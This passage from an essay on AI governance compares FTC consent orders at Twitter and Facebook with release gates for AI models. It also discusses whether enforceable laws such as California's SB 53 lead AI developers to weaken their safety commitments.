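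The complaint also shows how hard it is to get information, even with a subpoena. Bonta alleges that OpenAI supplied mainly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A release gate's log or an internal audit file would be useful evidence in such a dispute and could support either side.

### Twitter's security staff and the owner's instruction

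Orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, offer better evidence of what happens inside a company once a promise has legal force. The FTC often settles a case by having the company accept detailed duties for 20 years, and it can seek penalties in court if the company breaks them.

Twitter came under such an order in 2011 after lapses in security. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million because it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. A new order required a more thorough privacy and security programme with regular independent assessments. Musk bought the company that October.

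In December 2022 Musk gave a group of outside writers access to internal records for a series of articles known as the Twitter Files. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, described what followed in a February 2024 letter to Congress. By her account, Musk had reportedly told staff to give one of the writers full access to everything at Twitter, with "no limits at all". The company assigned this person a laptop and an internal account and planned to grant more privileges than an ordinary employee had. Longtime security employees worried that this would expose users' private information in violation of the order, and intervened. The outsiders never got direct access to the systems, and Twitter employees looked up material for them instead.

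This is the clearest recorded case of staff using a legal duty to resist the head of a technology company. Musk owned the company, had just dismissed about half its workforce and had a reputation for not tolerating refusals. The security staff couldn't overrule him, but they could cite a legal obligation he couldn't cancel, and the company had paid $150 million only months before for breaking the earlier order. They also offered him another way to get the articles written, which probably made the refusal easier to accept.

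But Khan's letter gives only one side's account. She wrote it to the House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority had accused her agency of harassing Musk, so she had reason to show that the order worked. The letter also doesn't prove that the employees would have given in without an order, since good security staff dislike giving outsiders unlimited access anyway.

The same order had less effect on a product launch. In a September 2023 court filing, the government cited former employees' testimony that Twitter had relaunched its paid service, Twitter Blue, too quickly for staff to follow the company's usual security and privacy review. Twitter's chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer had all resigned in November 2022. The Verge published a message in which a company lawyer warned that engineers would now have to certify compliance themselves,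 which the lawyer thought would put them at great personal and legal risk. An order gives staff grounds to refuse, but someone who knows the order has to be there, and staff have less time to object to a launch than to a request for a laptop.

### Facebook's compulsory reviews

Facebook's order is closer to a release gate, because the company must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document the result. Facebook accepted these duties in 2019, when it also agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order, and they took effect in 2020. An independent assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years.

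The order also protects the people who run the reviews. An independent board committee must approve the appointment of Facebook's compliance officers, and only that committee can remove them. Facebook's chief executive, Zuckerberg, accepted this term under threat of litigation, though a chief executive would strike a very similar sentence out of the Thursday rule. He and the compliance officers must also certify compliance to the FTC. A false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties for the person who signs it, which gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the reviews took place.

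The reviews did become routine, and every Facebook engineer has very likely heard of them, but it is less clear how good they are. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the order, and cited gaps that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. It proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme met the order. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the agency in court. The proposal would have given an outsider control over launches, which no AI developer has offered its evaluators.

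In 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including privacy reviews. Product teams would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. Automation may be sensible for a company that changes its products constantly, but because the product team answers the questionnaire, a product manager who describes a large change as small may get immediate approval.

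Both orders came after a violation, and the FTC wrote much of their content. SB 53 applies before anything has gone wrong, but it lets the developer decide most of what it commits to.

### Would companies promise less?

If the state can fine a company for breaking its promises, the company has a reason to make fewer of them. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, as saying that SB 53 requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. A cautious lawyer reviewing the Thursday framework would want to replace "until its safeguards pass review" with "following appropriate review". The company could then lawfully launch on Thursday, and the policy employee would lose their best argument against it.

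There are signs that enforceable laws may lead companies to promise less, though none of them is proof. In May 2026, three months after the Codex accusation, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and kept the more ambitious Preparedness Framework as a separate document. Anthropic dropped its nearly unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic attributed the change to its competitors' behaviour, and OpenAI had to write a document for European regulators anyway. Companies also weakened promises before any of these laws existed, so timing alone can't show that the laws were responsible.

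The objection applies to internal procedures too. A precise rule such as "all ten filters block 299 requests" is easy for engineers to follow, but also easy for a prosecutor to cite in court. California's complaint about OpenAI's internal policies has probably reminded lawyers at every developer of this. But vague procedures are also risky under SB 53, which requires a company to "implement" its framework. Without specific instructions to its engineers, the company would struggle to show that it had done so.

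Legislators can limit how far developers retreat from their commitments by deciding what a framework must contain. SB 53 does this in part. A developer can't leave out internal use or governance, and if it weakens a material term, it must publicly explain why. But the law sets no standard for what a framework says about the ten topics it must address, so a framework could cover all ten and still leave every release to the chief executive's judgement.

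The European rules are better on this point because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk doesn't depend on what the provider has promised, and the Commission can reject a framework it finds inadequate. An AI law could go further, as American drug law does, by requiring someone outside the launch team to approve the safety evidence for each covered model before release.

Setting minimum contents for safety commitments by law has drawbacks. If a legislature had fixed the required tests in 2023, they would be useless now, and companies may treat a legal minimum as all they need to do. Requirements about who decides and what happens when nobody replies should last longer than required test scores, since they don't depend on what the latest model can do.
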